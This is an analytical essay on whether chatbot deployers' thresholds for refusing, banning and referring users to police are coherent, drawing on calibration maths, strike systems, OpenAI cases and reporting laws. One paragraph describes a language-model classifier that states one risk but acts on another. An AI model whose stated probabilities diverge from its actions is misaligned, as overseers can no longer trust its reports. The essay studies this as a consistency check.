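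A disagreement about one user is weak evidence that the thresholds are inconsistent. The usual defence is that the reviewer had more information, as reviewers at OpenAI often do. For example, a user who looks dangerous in one message may turn out to be writing a screenplay. A classifier's score may also have been meant only as a ranking, not as a probability.

Disagreement about many users can show that the classifier, the reviewers or both are badly wrong, even before the deployer learns what any of the users did. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 accounts, giving each at least a 50% chance of an attack, and reviewers then put every one below 10%. At least about 500 of these users will attack someone if the classifier is calibrated, but fewer than about 100 will if the reviewers are.

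The reviewers' extra information can't explain this. Better information should raise some estimates and lower others without changing the average. If the classifier's average was 60%, the reviewers might put 600 users at 95% and 400 at 7.5%, which also averages 60%. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) proves the general rule that two calibrated estimates of one event can't fall in separate ranges on exactly the same set of cases.

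Calibration also limits how often two deciders' estimates can be far apart, even if each decider has information that the other lacks. The estimates can differ by 90 points or more in at most 20% of cases. In every such case, one decider gave the attack a chance of 10% or less and the other gave it 90% or more, so one of them gave the actual outcome a chance of 10% or less. A calibrated decider does that in at most 10% of cases, which gives the 20% limit for two. *Contradictory predictions* (2019) proves that the exact limit is about 18%.

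The limit is lower in the situations deployers usually face. If the reviewer sees everything the classifier saw and more, Burdzy and Pitman's limit for a 90-point difference falls to 10% of cases. The limit also falls when the harm is rare. If 1% of accounts belong to people who will attack someone, calibrated estimates can differ by 50 points or more in at most 4% of cases.

Two people who know each other's estimates have less reason to disagree. Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same opinion and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if their evidence differs. Common knowledge means that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends this to people who have only approximate common knowledge that their estimates lie in certain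 ranges, and proves a limit on how far apart the estimates can be. So if one manager bans a user at 30% and her colleague, after a long meeting with her, still declines to refer him at 2%, having looked at different files no longer explains their disagreement well. More likely, they started with different views of how often angry users attack people.

A single language model can also act like two decision-makers, stating one probability and acting on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests for this that don't assume the model maximises any exact set of values. Suppose a model used as a classifier states a 5% risk of a harm for one request and a 40% risk of the same harm for another, but blocks only the first. Either its decisions aren't based on the stated risks, or it has failed the order test.

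None of this reveals which decider is wrong. For that, the deployer needs outcome data, and Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe how to use it:

1. Collect the cases in which one model's estimates are much higher than the other's.
2. Find out how often the event happened in that group. The two models predict different averages for it, so the result proves at least one of them wrong.
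3. Correct the wrong model so that its average for the group matches what happened. This always makes it more accurate.
4. Repeat until the models agree on nearly everyone.

The models will still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever estimate is better for the person. A deployer can do either because the cases are few, but giving someone the benefit of the doubt is a harder choice when that person might commit a shooting than when they are applying for life insurance.

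### Testing with ranges

The tests so far have used exact thresholds, but an outsider usually knows only a range for each. In that case, a deployer fails a test only if every combination of values in those ranges fails it. If even one combination passes, the deployer may be using that one.

The order test compares the highest possible referral threshold with the lowest possible ban threshold. If the referral figure is lower, the two thresholds are out of order whatever their exact values. For example, if the ban threshold is between 20% and 40%, a referral threshold between 5% and 15% must be out of order, but one between 5% and 30% may not be.

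An outsider can test the distance between two thresholds by calculating the smallest and largest possible ratios of their odds. This is easier when an institution publishes the probabilities its words stand for. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees America's intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Suppose a deployer adopted that scale, banned users even when an attack was "unlikely", and referred them only when it was "very likely". The ratio would be smallest, about 4.9, with a ban threshold of 45% and a referral threshold of 80%, and largest, 76, with thresholds of 20% and 95%. If the company has accepted estimates of the harm from each kind of error that allow a ratio of at most 4, its thresholds are inconsistent with those estimates. If the estimates allow a ratio of up to 20, outsiders can't tell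 whether the thresholds are consistent with them.

Comparing kinds of harm takes two such calculations, one for each step. With these invented ranges, the same equal-cost and equal-effectiveness assumptions give:

| Step | Biological misuse | Fraud | How many times as bad biological misuse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.5% to 5% | 30% to 60% | 8.1 to 299 |
| Refer | 40% to 80% | 60% to 90% | 0.4 to 13.5 |

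The two ranges in the last column overlap between 8.1 and 13.5, so the deployer passes. Now suppose a leaked manual shows that the deployer always bans for biological misuse by 2%. The lowest figure for bans rises from 8.1 to 21, and the ranges no longer overlap. The deployer then fails whatever its exact thresholds are, so one good document about one threshold can be enough to show that they cannot all be right.

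The same test applies to estimates from two deciders. If a classifier rates an attack "likely", which ODNI defines as 55% to 80%, and a reviewer with the same evidence puts the probability below 10%, the ranges don't overlap and at least one estimate must be wrong.

An unknown threshold must have the same value in every test. Suppose a company passes the order test only if its ban threshold is below 20%, and passes the comparison between harms only if the same threshold is above 25%. No single value meets both conditions, so the company's ladder of thresholds is incoherent, even though it could pass either test separately. Its lawyers may miss the conflict if they answer a complaint about each test at different times.

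### Which combinations can be right

| Combination | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for one event rise from step to step, and nothing is known about the costs | Always coherent | Some costs fit any distance between them |
| A classifier and a better-informed reviewer disagree about one user | Always coherent | Their evidence differs, provided neither estimate is 0% or 100% |
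| The referral threshold is below the ban threshold | Coherent on conditions | The events differ, referrals don't include bans, or the deployer never uses a ban alone |
| Ban at 10%, refer at 90% | Coherent on conditions | The costs allow a ratio of 81 |
| Bans imply that one harm is 99 times as bad as another, and referrals imply 2.7 times | Coherent on conditions | Differences in false-alarm costs or effectiveness explain a factor of 37 |
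| Two calibrated deciders differ by 90 points or more | Coherent on conditions | It happens in at most 18% of cases, or 10% if one saw everything the other saw |
| Refer one user at 10%, only ban another at 20% | Never coherent | The event and the costs are the same for both |
| Ban at 10%, refer at 90%, after accepting costs that allow a ratio of at most 50 | Never coherent | The thresholds need a ratio of 81 |
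| Bans imply 99 times as bad and referrals 2.7 times, with equal false-alarm costs and equal effectiveness | Never coherent | Only severity is left to explain the thresholds, and it can't have two values |
| A 70% estimate and a 5% estimate of the same event on the same evidence | Never coherent | Costs can't change a probability |
| A classifier puts every flagged user above 50%, and reviewers put them all below 10% | Never coherent if both are meant to be calibrated | The same users can't attack at two different rates |

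## Adding up evidence across messages, strikes and time

A man with a grudge against his former landlord asks a chatbot where the landlord lives. A week later he asks when that street gets quiet at night, and the week after that he asks how long people go to prison for assault. No single message would justify a ban, but all three together might. Banning him after the third message is consistent with not banning him earlier, because the deployer's threshold applies to the probability of an attack given all the evidence so far.

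### How weak signals reach a ban

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each message. Start with the odds that the user will attack someone, and multiply them by how much likelier a dangerous user is than a harmless one to send the message:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a dangerous user sends it ÷ chance that a harmless user sends it).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If 23% of dangerous users and 5% of harmless ones would send a certain message, seeing that message multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous by 4.6.

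In the running example, the deployer bans at 0.98%, or odds of 99 to 10,000. If a user starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, the evidence has to multiply those odds by 99. An offence that brings an immediate ban must do this on its own. If three equally strong strikes lead to a ban, each has to multiply the odds by the cube root of 99, about 4.6.

| Strikes so far | Odds | Probability of an attack | Best response |
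|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | On the line between nothing and refusing |
| 1 | 0.00046 | 0.05% | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.21% | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.98% | On the line between refusing and banning |
| 4 | 0.046 | 4.4% | Refer |

A fourth strike would put the user well above the 1.72% referral threshold, but the deployer will never see one if it bans him at the third.

Few offences can multiply the odds that a user is dangerous by 99. Even if every dangerous user commits an offence, it can do so only if no more than about 1% of harmless users commit it too. If one harmless user in twenty breaks a rule, breaking it once can multiply the odds by 20 at most, and on these figures that isn't enough to justify a ban. If the feared attack were ten times as harmful, the ban threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and an offence that multiplied the odds by 10 would be enough.

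### Why rewording a request adds little

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each message is independent evidence. Novelists and poisoners will both often reword a question about poison after a refusal. If 60% of harmless users and 75% of dangerous ones try again, a reworded request multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous by only 1.25. The original request and two rewordings together multiply the odds by about 7, which puts the probability at 0.07%. Counting all three as full strikes would give 0.98%, about fourteen times too high.

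The same error can repeat. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) gives an example of a harmless violation in which a user jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner. Someone who jokes like this once will probably do it again, and a classifier that misunderstood the first joke will probably misunderstand the next, so five such flags are hardly better evidence than one.

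According to *Counting strikes*, Meta may count several pieces of content as a single strike if it removes them at once without notifying the user each time. If the user wasn't notified between violations, the later ones are weak evidence of how he responds to being told to stop.

A repeat violation after a clear explanation can be much stronger evidence that a user is dangerous, because it is easier for a harmless user to stop. Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, wrote that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, so slightly more than 20% did. If nearly all of these users were harmless, a further violation could multiply the odds that a user is dangerous by a little under 5 at most, and only if every dangerous user committed one. That maximum is barely above the 4.6 that a three-strike rule needs in the running example. The figures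 come from a social network where many violations are mild, so a chatbot company would need its own data.

### Reading a strike system

YouTube typically gives only a warning for a first violation. The next brings a strike and a one-week freeze on posting. A second strike within 90 days brings a two-week freeze, and a third may bring permanent removal, so a channel usually has to break the rules four times before YouTube removes it.

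Facebook is slower to restrict people. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists a warning for the first strike, limits on specific features for the second to sixth, and posting bans of 1, 3, 7 and 30 days for the seventh to tenth. But according to *Disabling accounts*, Meta may impose 30-day posting bans or remove an account after five strikes, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. To find out how many strikes end an account, an outsider has to test both five and ten.

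The more violations a platform allows, the less each one has to reveal. With the running example's starting odds and ban threshold, the figures are:

| Violations before removal | How much each must multiply the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

YouTube and Meta use strikes mainly to prevent further violations rather than attacks, so these estimates don't describe what either company believes. A platform that allows many strikes before a ban may consider each violation weak evidence, or it may consider wrongful bans very harmful and therefore require more evidence in total. Strikes also deter users, regardless of how much evidence they provide.

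YouTube may remove a channel after a single case of severe abuse, and Meta may disable an account after a single post of child sexual exploitation. The boundary between offences that count towards a total and offences that end an account therefore matters a great deal. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, upheld a permanent Instagram ban for severe threats against a journalist. But the Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* says it found Meta's distinction between "severe" violations, which earn strikes, and "egregious" ones, which bring immediate removal, unclear and often contradictory. In a three-strike version of the running example, moving a post across that boundary changes its assumed strength as evidence from 4.6 to 99, and two moderators could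 place the same threat on different sides without noticing.

### What expiry implies about old evidence

YouTube's strikes expire after 90 days and Meta's after a year. If strikes measure risk, expiry implies that old misconduct eventually stops helping to predict what a user will do. That is plausible for a man who was furious about a divorce in March and has calmed down by December. It is less plausible that the evidence keeps its full predictive value until the day the strike expires and then loses it all at once.

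Results would differ if strikes faded gradually instead of expiring after 90 days. If a strike lost half its weight every 90 days, its multiplier would fall from 4.6 to the square root of that, 2.2, after 90 days and to 1.5 after 180. Suppose one user gets strikes on days 0, 45 and 89, and another on days 0, 45 and 91. With gradual fading, by the third strike the first user's odds have been multiplied by about 30 and the second's by about 29. With a 90-day expiry, the figures are 99 and 21, so the deployer bans only the first user.

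A fixed expiry also lets a patient offender continue indefinitely. Someone who gets a strike every 46 days never has three within 90 days. With gradual fading, they would cross the ban threshold at their seventh strike, about nine months after the first. Under Meta's one-year expiry, they would reach eight active strikes, enough for a three-day posting ban on Facebook. Fixed dates are easier to explain to users, though, so a company might reasonably accept that some patient offenders will avoid a ban.

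Good behaviour is another reason to discount a strike. If 60% of dangerous users and 20% of harmless ones would break the rules again within 90 days, a clean 90 days halves the odds that the user is dangerous (40/80). It would fully cancel a strike that had multiplied those odds by 4.6 only if about 83% of dangerous users, rather than 60%, reoffended in that time. But good behaviour can't be the reason YouTube's strikes expire, because they expire on schedule even if the user earns more. It fits YouTube's warnings better, since a warning can expire after 90 days if the user takes a training course and doesn't break the same policy again.

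YouTube's warnings were once permanent, even though its strikes expired after 90 days (*Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, 2019). This was backwards as a measure of risk, because the mildest response left the longest record. It makes sense if the warning recorded that the user had been told the rules, which is still true three months later, when any anger behind the violation may have faded.

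Meta's time limits are harder to explain by risk alone. The company gives no strikes for most violations in posts over 90 days old, but it goes back four years for more severe ones. If Meta finds a severe violation today in a three-year-old post, the user gets a strike that lasts a year. If it had found the violation immediately, the strike would have expired two years ago, even though the post would be just as old. Meta could answer that a user caught immediately has already served the penalty and had time to learn from it.

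### OpenAI's warning and 24-hour suspension

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI introduced new measures for ChatGPT users who seek material that sexualises children. A warning screen directs them to specialist support, and OpenAI then suspends their accounts for 24 hours, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation, and that repeat offenders may face longer restrictions and eventually have their accounts closed or be reported to the authorities.

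Neither report gives the number of repeats that leads to a ban. If the second attempt is enough, the two attempts together have to justify the ban, and the second probably contributes more. By then the user has read about the consequences, lost access for a day and had to start a new conversation. Someone who was curious or had phrased a question badly has good reason to stop. The pause also makes it less likely that the second attempt is just a rewording of the first. In the running example, if the first attempt multiplies the odds by 5, the second has to multiply them by about 20. It would do so if 60% of dangerous users tried again and only 3% of the others did.

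OpenAI's earlier policy was stricter. *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (September 2025) said that the company reported all instances of abuse material, "including uploads and requests", and immediately banned the accounts. The difference between having such material and asking for it therefore can't fully explain why some users now get a warning. OpenAI may have decided that a single request is weaker evidence than it used to think, or that a warning prevents more abuse than a ban. The warnings may instead be for vaguer attempts that it never counted as requests for abuse material, in which case both policies can apply at once. If OpenAI has changed its mind, it should withdraw the older statement.

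Any count of violations also depends on the tool that detects them. OpenAI released a new image classifier on the same day, and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flag from the new classifier is therefore at least about twice as strong as evidence. If each flag from the old tool multiplied the odds by 4.6, two flags from the new one would be nearly as strong as three from the old one. A company that improves its classifier but keeps the same strike limit makes its ban policy more lenient towards the people it flags.

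### Waiting before and after a ban

A deployer can defend a high referral threshold on the grounds that waiting lets it learn more. If it waits a week, the user's messages may make the danger clearer, and it can still refer him then, whereas it can't undo a police visit.

In the running example, a user has a 2% chance of attacking someone within 30 days, and referring him now is better than banning or refusing alone. But after another week of chats, the deployer expects one such user in ten to look much worse, at 15%, and the other nine to look safer, at about 0.56%, which still averages 2%. A quarter of the users who would attack within the 30 days will do so before that week is over.

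| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Refer now | 18,900 |
| Ban now and learn nothing more | 19,698 |
| Keep refusing harmful requests, read the chats for a week, and refer only if the estimate reaches 15% | 16,963 |

Waiting is best, even after counting the attacks that happen during the wait. It spares nine in ten users a police visit, and the deployer still refers most of those who turn out to be dangerous. It is therefore consistent for a deployer that keeps the account open not to refer a user who has a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though the simple referral threshold is 1.72%.

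Once the deployer bans him, it can't justify not calling the police by saying it is waiting for next week's messages, because he won't be able to send any. The choice is then between the first two rows of the table, and referring is better. In this example, the ban also loses more than it gains. It saves only about 100 units compared with refusing, but gives up the chance to read another week of chats, which was worth nearly 2,000.

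Some evidence suggests that restrictions hide what people are doing. Bickert wrote that Facebook's long posting bans had made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, which was one reason the company reduced them. She gave no figures. A Facebook user under a posting ban can still read the site, so a complete ban from a chatbot should hide more.

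A deployer can still learn more about a user after banning them, because its staff may not have read all the stored conversations and a frightened relative may write in. This possibility justifies delaying a referral until a thorough review is finished, but not closing the case.

The deployer might reply that banned users often open new accounts, which it can detect. In the example, banning the user and waiting is better than an immediate referral if at least 29% of such users return within days, the deployer recognises them, and their new chats are as revealing as the old ones would have been. A company that relies on this reply should therefore know what percentage of its own banned users return that soon. A rule against new accounts, such as YouTube's ban on acquiring another channel during a restriction, doesn't provide that figure. A company can also fail to recognise a returning user,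 as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose second account it found only after the attack.

Hearing nothing more from a user is much weaker evidence of safety after a ban than while his account is open. Even good detection of new accounts may not help. If the company closes each one as soon as it recognises the user, it learns that he came back but not what he is planning. To learn more, it would have to let him use the account, which means not enforcing the ban. The users it fails to recognise may also be the more dangerous ones, since someone planning an attack has more reason to use a different name or a competitor's chatbot.

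A deployer may have good reason to ban a suspect at once if talking to the AI is making him more dangerous. But then it also has to decide right away whether to refer him, with only the evidence it already has.

### Lifting a ban

If a ban was right yesterday, lifting it today is justified only if something has changed. The deployer may have new evidence, or have found that it misread the old evidence. The danger may have decreased, or the ban may have become less useful, perhaps because the model now refuses the requests that made the user dangerous. An apology from the user is weak evidence, because dangerous users can apologize too.

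Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco for a woman suing as Jane Doe, describes a ban that OpenAI imposed, upheld and lifted within two days. It says the company deactivated her former boyfriend's account around 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company told him the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored the account and apologised, saying it had been "incorrectly deactivated".

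Unless new evidence arrived, OpenAI must have read the old evidence differently, because the danger can't have faded overnight and bans were no less useful than before. The two decisions can still be consistent if the second reviewer noticed something the first had missed. The emails quoted in the complaint don't show what that might have been.

The complaint faults the reviewer for restoring an account that contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But that title comes from a screenshot the man sent around 25 September, almost four weeks after the restoration, so it doesn't show what the reviewer saw. Another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", may be less alarming than it sounds. The man believed he had cured sleep apnoea, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a law professor's commentary, suggests that the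 title refers to his theory that apnoea in pregnant women suffocates the foetus. For a reviewer who knows about that theory, the title is hardly evidence of violence.

The reason for lifting a ban determines how much suspicion should remain. When Meta finds that a post followed its rules, it removes the strike so that the post won't count against the user again. Removing the strike is right if the post was harmless, but wrong if the reviewer still finds the evidence worrying and thinks it falls slightly short of a ban. In the running example, if a user is restored at 0.9%, the deployer should ban him again once new evidence multiplies his odds by only 1.1. If he is restored because the flag was a complete mistake, he goes back to 1 in 10,000, and the new evidence must multiply his odds by 99.

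This affects what OpenAI should have done next. Within days of the restoration, the man sent its safety team a ChatGPT-generated report attacking Doe by name, and wrote that getting help was "a matter of life or death". On 13 November Doe herself told OpenAI that he was stalking her and asked it to ban him. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Her lawyers count the flag, his emails and her report as three separate signals. If each multiplied the odds by 4.6, all three would just reach the ban threshold, but the emails and her report alone would give a probability of only 0.21%. The real figures could be quite different. His emails repeated ideas that were already in his chats, so they added less evidence than an independent signal would. Doe's report could add more, because she knew how he behaved offline and could tell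 OpenAI things that weren't in any chat log.

The police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility. According to the complaint, the arrest proved the original ban right. The arrest is a reason to check OpenAI's judgement, but even an accurate 0.5% estimate will sometimes be about a person who turns violent, and making bomb threats is different from making a mass-casualty weapon.

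OpenAI suspended the account again on 8 April, when it was "first informed of the situation", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This seems to conflict with Doe's report in November, unless "the situation" meant his arrest or release. Either would have been new evidence, so suspending the account again was consistent with having restored it earlier. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs.

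The judge's order doesn't imply that the man had crossed OpenAI's ban threshold. As Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains, a California court weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning the case against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime. The stronger the plaintiff's showing on one, the less she has to show on the other. This resembles comparing the odds with the ratio of harms, but the odds here are of winning a lawsuit. A three-week suspension also does less harm to an innocent user than a permanent ban, which is a reason to order it on weaker evidence. OpenAI objected that blocking all of someone's use of ChatGPT could violate his right to free speech, and the man had no say at the hearing.

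The court can learn almost nothing from three weeks without access about whether he would misuse ChatGPT again, because he has no opportunity to. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as the chat logs or a medical assessment. Platforms that use fixed suspensions have the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* suggests that Meta consider long but time-limited suspensions for some egregious violations with mitigating factors. When such a suspension ends automatically, the platform assumes that the danger has faded or that the user has learned his lesson, and it finds out whether that is true only after he has the account back.

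## Allowing for steps taken on grounds other than risk

Every test so far has assumed that a company bans or refers a user because of the risk that he will do harm. A company could answer that it had other reasons. It may have banned a user because he broke a rule and deserved it, reported him because the law required it, or stayed silent because it thinks private conversations should stay private. If so, comparing its thresholds may show nothing about how it weighs risk.

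To help sort these replies, we can ask whether the company would have acted differently if it had thought the user more or less dangerous. If no change in the risk would have changed its decision, the step doesn't belong in the test. If a large enough change would have, the step stays in the test, and the ground the company cites only alters the harm from a false alarm or the benefit of acting.

### Deterrence

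A ban may lead other people who hear of it to behave better. Stigler (1970) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that penalties also have to leave offenders a reason not to do something worse, which economists call marginal deterrence. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. If a deployer reported everyone who asked how to pick a lock, its penalties would give those users no further reason to avoid asking about bombs.

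Deterrence changes a cost in the threshold formula, so a step taken to deter others can stay in the consistency test. Suppose each referral also prevents d units of harm by deterring other people, whether or not the referred user was dangerous. The referral is then worth making when pb + d > (1 − p)c, so the threshold becomes (c − d)/(c + b). In the running example, where c is 4,900 and b is 280,000, a deterrent effect of 2,000 units lowers the referral threshold from 1.72% to 1.02%. If referrals for small offences instead weaken marginal deterrence by 2,000 units, d is −2,000 and the threshold rises to 2.42%.

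If d exceeded 4,900, then under the formula the company should refer even people it knew to be harmless. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a company that relies on deterrence also needs a limit on whom it may make an example of. Stigler himself counted the conviction of innocent people among the costs of enforcement, partly because it reduces public confidence in the system.

For referrals, d is probably small. A penalty deters only people who hear about it, and no company promises to tell users that it has reported them, whereas a banned user at least knows that he has lost his account. News of an arrest may still deter some readers.

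Marginal deterrence can also justify ignoring some violations. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied an authority that monitors minor and serious acts at the same rate but can punish them at different rates, much as a deployer might run one classifier over every chat. They found that some very minor acts should be legal. A company may therefore have good reason to ignore a petty violation even when the company is certain it occurred.

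Graduated penalties are harder to allow for, because they depend on what the offender did after the last penalty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. Those that lasted tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated or serious offences more heavily. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules might accept a little saké as the penalty, though the village could eventually banish a persistent offender. A light penalty is a reminder to someone who slipped up or was desperate, and it reassures everyone else that somebody is watching.

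Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed something similar for regulating businesses in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid goes from persuasion at the bottom through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up when a firm fails to respond and moves back down when it cooperates.

A deployer that works this way may take a harsher step against the less risky of two users. Suppose misuse does 1,000 units of harm, a ban prevents 90% of it, and a wrongful ban does 99 units more harm than a wrongful warning. For a new user, a warning prevents 60% of the harm, so a ban prevents 300 more units and is worthwhile if the probability of misuse is above 25%. For a user who has ignored two warnings, a third would prevent only 10%, so a ban prevents 800 more units and is worthwhile above 11%. The deployer should therefore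 warn a new user at 20% and ban the repeat offender at 15%. An outsider who assumed that a ban adds the same benefit for both users would find that these decisions fail the order test.

### Punishment for a proven breach

A company may ban a user simply because it is sure that he broke a serious rule. Suppose its reviewers are 97% sure that a man asked for help planning a beating, and put the chance that he will injure anyone within 30 days at 0.5%. If the ban is a punishment, the decision depends only on the 97%. An outsider can't infer from the ban how dangerous the company thought he was, so the ban isn't evidence that the company should have called the police.

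A ban imposed as a punishment, rather than to reduce risk, can't be compared with the referral threshold, but it still has a threshold of its own. A company that bans users once it is 60% certain they broke the rules is treating a wrongful punishment as 1.5 times as bad as letting a guilty user off. An outsider can check whether the company's other punishments imply the same ratio.

An outsider can also look for signs that a ban is a punishment. A company that bans users to punish them should treat equal breaches equally, and should reject an appeal in which the user argues only that they are no danger to anyone. If it bans only the angrier of two users who broke the same rule in the same way, or lifts bans once users calm down, it is managing risk.

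Many companies probably have both aims. If the breach alone would have led to a ban, the estimate of future harm made no difference, so the test doesn't apply. If the breach would normally have led to a warning, but the company went further because the user frightened its reviewers, the test applies in full.

### Legal duties to report

When the law requires a company to report someone, the company has no threshold of its own to justify. The clearest American example concerns child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider must report an apparent violation as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of the facts. If the facts indicate only that a violation may be planned or imminent, the provider may report them but doesn't have to. The consistency test therefore excludes reports of apparent past abuse but still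 covers reports about what a user might do next.

The decision to look for such material also stays in the comparison, because the law doesn't require providers to monitor anyone or scan for anything. A company that never looks will rarely have the knowledge that triggers the duty.

In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and enticement and raised the maximum fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. For the largest providers, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. Providers are largely immune from lawsuits over the reports they make. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore report almost everything, since it can be fined for failing to report while the harm from its false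 alarms falls on other people. Cheon and colleagues cite a study of this reporting system that documented weak reports and overloaded police.

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act permits a company to disclose threats of violence but does not require it to. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots. If it does, a company that sees no emergency would need the user's consent or another exception to pass on the user's messages, but could still ban the user under its own terms. The law might then explain why there is a wide range of risk at which the company bans users without referring them. In a real emergency, the company can choose whether to disclose, so that choice can be tested for consistency.

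Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes it compulsory to report a suspected threat to life or safety. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. A single suspicion can therefore be enough for a report but not for a suspension under Article 23. A private chatbot may fall outside Article 23, which covers services that spread content to the public.

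Therapists in California have had a comparable duty since the Tarasoff case. In 1969 a patient told his therapist in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. He then stopped coming to therapy, so reporting him ended the therapist's chance to learn more. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months after revealing his plan. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues cite a proposal by Lior for a narrow duty of this kind for AI companies. The company would judge what counts as serious danger, and a court would review that judgement after an attack, when the danger looks obvious.

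| Rule | What triggers it | Report | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of an apparent violation | Must | Not required |
| The same law | Signs of a planned or imminent violation | May | Not required |
| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | May | Not required |
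| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Must | Not required |
| Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Frequent, manifestly illegal content after a warning | Not required | Must suspend for a time |
| California therapists' duty | Serious threat against an identifiable victim | Must protect, for example by telling the victim and the police | Not required |

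None of these laws requires a company to ban the person it reports, so a deployer that bans everyone it reports can't say the laws required it to.

### What Canada's bill would add

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require chatbot companies to describe any protocols they have for referring serious risks to the police and to publish data on how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* states that the bill would also require "emergency measures in crisis situations". It would apparently not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

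Disclosure would leave the referral threshold to each company, so the test would still cover referrals, and outsiders would have better data for it. But a company with no criteria for going to the police could apparently comply by saying so. The bill would have companies disclose their criteria "if any exist", according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article from an advocacy group.

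The same article argues that companies will take the clause as encouragement to give the police sensitive chats. That could happen even without a duty to report. A company that has to publish its number of referrals may fear press coverage of a missed attack more than a complaint from a wrongly reported user. The bill would then lower thresholds by changing the company's incentives, even though the harm to users would not change.

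The bill may still change. In early December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). In September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. The Canadian Press noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill.

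### Banks report customers and keep them

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves the proceeds of crime. They don't have to close the account, and the authorities sometimes ask them to keep it open so that investigators can trace the money. The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

A bank can therefore report a customer at a fairly low probability of money laundering and close the account only at a much higher one. Both thresholds apply to the same event, but their order is the reverse of a deployer's, which bans a user at a lower probability than it refers one. The bank's thresholds are consistent because reporting a customer and closing the account are separate choices.

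The harm of a mistake also differs between banks and chatbots. A bank's report goes to a financial intelligence unit in the US Treasury, and many innocent customers will never notice any effect, whereas losing an account can leave someone unable to receive wages or pay rent. For a chatbot user, a mistaken referral is usually worse than a mistaken ban, because he can open another chatbot in a minute but can't undo a police visit that follows a referral.

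Lawmakers could make chatbot referrals more like bank reports by creating an office to examine them before the police act. If that office dismissed most of the false alarms, a deployer might be right to refer users at a lower probability than it bans them. America's clearing house for child abuse reports wouldn't be a good model, because it has to make every report available to the police after its review. The deadline for bank reports wouldn't work either, because banks normally have 30 days to file and a user may be planning to attack a school within days.

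### Privacy as a limit

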